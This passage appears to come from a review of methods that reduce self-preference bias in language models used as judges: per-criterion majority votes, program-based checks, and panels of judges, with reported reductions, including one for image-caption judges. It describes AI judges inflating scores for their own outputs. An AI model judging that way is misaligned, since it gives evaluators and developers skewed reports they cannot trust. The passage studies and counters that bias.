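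Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This makes it harder for one attractive feature to decide the result. It reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent in four judges that had favoured themselves. The reduction was 69.9 percent for LongCat, so the other three must have improved much less on average. The method doesn't remove a preference that affects most of the five choices, such as one for the judge's own way of explaining things.

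In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, self-preference persisted even when a program could have checked the requirements, because a model still decided whether an answer met them. Running the program instead removes the problem for those requirements. Only a reader can assess the others, and those about communication were among the most affected. Dropping items on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference, but a test without those items measures less.

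A panel of judges dilutes each member's preference for its own work. If one of five judges adds 10 points to its own answer, that answer's average score rises by only 2. In the instruction test, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference, and it did not lower accuracy. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

Koyama and colleagues combined five judges of image captions into a panel, weighting them to match human ratings. Without reference captions, InternVL2.5-8B scored its own captions 3.03 standard deviations higher than the average judge did, while the panel scored them only 0.34 higher. The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did alone. But a panel can't remove a preference that most of its members share. Leaving out the model that wrote an answer prevents it from scoring its own work,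 but related models on the panel may still favour that answer.
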